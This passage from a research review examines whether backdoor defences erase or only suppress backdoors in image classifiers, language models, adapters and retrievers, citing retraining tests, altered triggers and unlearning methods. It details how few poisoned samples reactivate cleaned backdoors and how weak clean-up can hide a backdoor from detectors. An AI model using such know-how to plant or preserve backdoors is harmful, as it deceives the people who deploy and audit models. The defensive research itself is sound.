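All three tests need the last column because any model learns a backdoor if it trains on triggered images for long enough, and some altered patterns fool even models that nobody has attacked.

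SCRUB-FL's full name refers to cleansing representations, but Wehbi and colleagues report none of these tests. Their forgetting loss depends only on the model's final probabilities, and training can equalise those probabilities mainly by changing the last layers.

### What hidden activity shows

Zhu and colleagues measure how much of a backdoor remains in a cleaned model with what they call the backdoor existence coefficient.

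1. In each layer of the backdoored model, they find the neurons whose activity changes most when they add the trigger.
2. They run triggered images through the backdoored model $A$, the cleaned model $D$ and a clean model $C$, and record the activity of those neurons in each.
3. They compare the recordings by centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two models respond to a set of images in the same pattern.
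4. They rescale the score so that the backdoored model gets 1 and the clean model gets 0, and average it over the $N$ layers.

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}} .$$

If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 in the cleaned model and 0.4 in the clean model, that layer scores (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

The coefficient was often high in models whose ASR was close to zero. It was notably high after feature shift tuning (FST), even though FST had brought the average ASR on CIFAR-10 down to 2.4%. FST reinitialises the network's last layer, so that layer seems to be blocking a signal that earlier layers still carry. The coefficient was lower after I-BAU and two other methods that resemble adversarial training.

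A high coefficient doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. The cleaned model started from the backdoored model's weights and the clean model presumably didn't, so some of the similarity may be unrelated to the trigger. But Zhu and colleagues also found that, for most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate in models with a higher coefficient, as one would expect if the coefficient measures the backdoor itself.

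### How quickly the backdoor returns

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues retrained cleaned image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of these images that carried the trigger was less than 1% of the number in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% poisoned training data.

None of the practical clean-up methods tested erased the backdoor. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% on average in models cleaned with ANP, a pruning method, and to about 85% in models cleaned with FST. Models that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the retraining was too weak to plant a new one.

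One method, exact purification, passed, but it is impractical because it needs the real trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, over four attacks on CIFAR-10 for exact purification and for Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues propose.

| Network and share of data poisoned | Exact purification | After retraining | PAM | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
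| ResNet-18, 5% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18, 10% | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, 5% | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| DenseNet-161, 5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the cleaned weights $W_1$ in varying proportions, $(1-t)W_0 + tW_1$, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of each mixture. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, it had already passed 20% when they made up somewhat more than half. These methods had stopped soon after the ASR fell, at a point where a little retraining could bring the backdoor back. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also suggested that ordinary clean-up stops too close to the backdoored model.

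PAM therefore calculates each training step from a model slightly closer to the backdoored one:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the distance moved back towards $W_0$. At that point more of the backdoor is active, so the gradient is larger and pushes the model further away. PAM works without the real trigger, using clean images and patterns that an existing method, BTI-DBF, recovers from the model. It lowers clean accuracy by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, one subtle trigger returned to 14.3% after retraining.

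BTI-DBF on its own also trains on estimated triggers, and its models were vulnerable to retraining even though their attack success rate (ASR) was low. An inaccurate generator in SCRUB-FL might therefore lead to the same ASR as an accurate one but leave much more of the backdoor in place.

The success of exact purification is harder to interpret, because a slow return of the backdoor may mean that the model has learned an opposing response. In the two-weight example, training with the real square can push $w_2$ below zero, so that the square counts against "speed limit". From $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, retraining takes 8 steps to restore the backdoor instead of 2, even though the hidden neuron responds to the square as strongly as before. Only a test of hidden activity could distinguish this from erasure.

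### Retraining tests on language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on language models with low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to an existing model, whose own weights don't change. If the backdoor is entirely in the adapter, the model without the adapter is an exact standard for erasure.

One defence looks for the direction in which a trigger shifts the adapter's output and removes that direction from the adapter's weights. For a unit vector $u$ in that direction and an adapter matrix $B$, the new matrix is $B' = (I - uu^{\top})B$. Removing one direction from each part of a small Qwen model's adapter cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%, averaged over 20 variants of the trigger.

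After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the cleaned model responded to the trigger on all 12 test prompts. Removing more directions, on both the input and output sides of the adapter, gradually made the backdoor harder to restore.

| Directions removed | Trigger's remaining effect on the adapter (%) | ASR after one epoch (%) | ASR after two epochs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58.3 | 100 | 100 |
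| 2 | 36.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 41.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 0 | 100 |
| No adapter | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Removing one direction was enough to stop the trigger from working, but it took six to make the model as slow to relearn the backdoor as one that never had it. Erasure in this experiment was a matter of degree, which the original ASR couldn't measure. A retraining test can also easily mislead. After two epochs, the original model had learned the backdoor too, so those results alone would have shown no difference between methods.

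With 12 prompts, each one counts for 8.3 percentage points, so the trend matters more than the exact percentages. Fu and Gao also found that an adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples reached an ASR of only 41.7% after two epochs, although it had never contained a backdoor. This is direct evidence that other training can slow a backdoor's return. Their second method uses this effect by removing the trigger's directions and then adding directions from a harmless adapter. It held the ASR to about 43% after two epochs, measured on a larger set of 50 prompts, but this doesn't mean it erased more of the backdoor than returning to the original model would.

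*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, ICLR 2026) presents a purification method for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean model for comparison, which is close to a federated server's position. Fu and Gao tested a projection method by Li and Kim that reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but the rate returned to between 91.7% and 97.2% after one epoch. For that method they cite a preprint from October 2026, months after the conference paper, so these figures may not apply to the ICLR method.

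A test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, supports the same conclusion. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), models cleaned by two older methods, including Fine-Pruning, regained a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The backdoor returned much more slowly in models cleaned by the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but the comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it can't show how long starting from scratch would take.

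### Altered triggers

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, but an attacker who can only send inputs to a deployed model might still try a different version of the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested whether small changes to a trigger could make it work again on cleaned models. The table shows ASRs in per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks, for the four methods that had reduced the original trigger's ASR to below 7%. The last row is a control.

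| Model | Original trigger | Altered, with access to the weights | Altered, with queries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| After FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| After SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| After FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Clean model | – | 85.0 | 57.0 |

As the last row shows, the altered triggers worked 85.0% of the time on a model that never had a backdoor, slightly more often than on models cleaned by I-BAU. Most of what the test found on CIFAR-10 is therefore an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples, not evidence that the backdoor survives. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where altered triggers worked 71.0% of the time on cleaned models and 39.8% on models that never had a backdoor, so part of the backdoor probably remained, at least after some of the methods.

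Min and colleagues designed their test to address this problem. They used a model cleaned by exact purification as a substitute for a clean model, and penalised any alteration that also fooled it. The remaining alterations raised the ASR on cleaned models by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models or on images without a trigger. This is better evidence that the cleaned models had kept part of the original backdoor. Alterations prepared for one clean-up method worked on models cleaned by other methods 32.1% of the time on average, so keeping the method secret would be only a partial defence.

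### When only part of the poison is known

Unlike SCRUB-FL and I-BAU, many unlearning methods start from a list of known poisoned images. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning, assumes that the model's owner has already identified the poisoned data. Even with this advantage, methods varied greatly in how well they removed the poison, depending on the kind of attack and its setting. For example, the PGU method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled CIFAR-10 images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

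Pawelczyk and colleagues state a more general conclusion in the title of their 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites their work for the point that unlearning is difficult when not all the manipulated data is known. Goel and colleagues had the same difficulty with retraining, because the poisoned data they had missed reintroduced the backdoor.

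Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improve on Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method that did best in Goel and colleagues' tests. It doesn't retrain the model. For each weight $\theta_i$, it estimates the weight's importance to the identified poison, $I_i^{\text{poison}}$, and to the rest of the training data, $I_i^{\text{rest}}$. It then shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poison:

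$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i\,\theta_i \quad \text{if } I_i^{\text{poison}} > \alpha\, I_i^{\text{rest}}, \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_i^{\text{rest}}}{I_i^{\text{poison}}},\, 1\right).$$

The rest of the data still contains the undiscovered poison, but averaging dilutes it. Suppose a weight has an importance of 8 on triggered images and 0.4 on clean ones, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. If 2% of the data is poisoned and the owner finds half of the poison, the weight's average importance to the rest is 0.48. Since 8 is more than $10 \times 0.48 = 4.8$, the method shrinks the weight to 6% of its size.

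This works only if the poison is rare. If 12% of the data is poisoned, as in SCRUB-FL's experiments with 40% malicious clients, and the owner again finds half of the poisoned data, the average rises to about 0.89. The threshold is then 8.9, so the method does not change the weight. Schoepf and colleagues tested poisoning rates between 0.2% and 2%.

One of Potion's two changes is to how it estimates importance. An earlier variant of the method used the gradient of the squared length $n^2$ of the model's output. Since $\partial n^2/\partial\theta = 2n\,\partial n/\partial\theta$, an image with an output ten times as long had ten times the influence. Potion uses the gradient of the length itself, which makes extreme estimates less common and so damages fewer useful weights.

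The other change is a search for the right settings. The owner can't measure how well a method removes undiscovered poison, so the search uses accuracy on the identified poison and chooses settings somewhat stronger than that accuracy seems to require. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the identified share ranged from a single image to all the poison.

| Method | Poison removed (%) | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
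| --- | --- | --- |
| Potion | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4 | 5.7 |
| Full retraining without the identified poison | 40.7 | – |

Schoepf and colleagues use a demanding test of removal, measuring whether the model gives triggered images their correct labels. But they check only the model's outputs. Their method could in principle shrink early weights as well as late ones, which would make it a good candidate for the hidden-activity and retraining tests. However, a federated server would have trouble using it because the server has no training data.

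For language models, *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first detects poisoned samples, then trains a student model to differ from its teacher on those samples, which is distillation in reverse. The paper reports better detection and purification than earlier methods, but the approach still depends on what the detector finds.

### Can unlearning one backdoor remove another?

A server might not need to find the attacker's trigger if unlearning a different one had the same effect. Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does.

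Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied language models with eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary text, adding that backdoor's trigger to 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation unchanged. Each step used 1,024 samples, so removing a backdoor took only about 200 triggered samples.

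In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect, so the backdoors weren't simply fading. Removing backdoors of other kinds left the fixed-sentence backdoors working almost perfectly.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activity of every component of the network on triggered text. They then added up the differences between two removals:

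$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \,\bigr| .$$

If removal $i$ shifts three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and removal $j$ shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance between the two removals is 0.2. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it caused shifts close to those caused by removing the other backdoor directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95. The other backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, and then its ASR dropped sharply.

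The untargeted backdoors were unknown only in that the removal training didn't use them. All eight triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words. A backdoor with another form of trigger might survive. Bouger and colleagues also judge success by ASR, and the activity shifts they use as a reference come from removals that may only hide a backdoor.

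*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases a method on this effect, in which the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. The planted backdoor has to produce the same kind of response as the unknown one, because the evidence for shared internal changes comes from backdoors with the same task. The defender would therefore have to guess what response the attacker wanted, but not the trigger.

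Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) report the opposite result in *Backdoor in the Loop*. They studied a retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents for a language model to read. They planted a second backdoor in a retriever that already had one, then unlearned the second. The original backdoor still worked, but one detection method, based on spectral signatures, became much worse at separating triggered inputs from clean ones. Its average distance from chance performance fell from 46.5 points to 29.3, where 50 would be perfect. A weak clean-up can therefore make a backdoor harder to detect without removing it.

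The two results are compatible, because the retriever result doesn't show that a thorough clean-up would have failed. Xu, Hua and Xiao kept the clean-up short because they wanted the original backdoor to survive, whereas Bouger and colleagues trained for longer than was needed to remove the targeted trigger. If the retriever has a similar threshold, a short clean-up could remove the planted backdoor and stop before it affected the original one. The two backdoors in the retriever also changed its results in different ways, so removing one may have shifted different parts of the network, as with the fixed-sentence backdoors.

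Researchers could separate these explanations by planting a second backdoor in copies of one model and continuing the removal for different lengths of time. The second backdoor's response would be similar to the original's in some copies and different in others. If length matters, the original backdoor should eventually fail in both cases. If similarity matters more, the original backdoor should survive long training when the responses differ.

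None of these experiments used federated training, nor did the tests of reactivation or partial identification. In each case, the researchers planted the backdoors directly in a single model or adapter. A federated backdoor may build up over hundreds of rounds of averaging, with honest clients' updates disturbing it along the way. It isn't known whether this makes it more or less like the kind of shared structure that Bouger and colleagues found. Retraining is also a practical risk in federated learning, because if training continues after the clean-up, a remaining attacker can supply the few triggered examples that brought the backdoor back in Min and colleagues' experiments.
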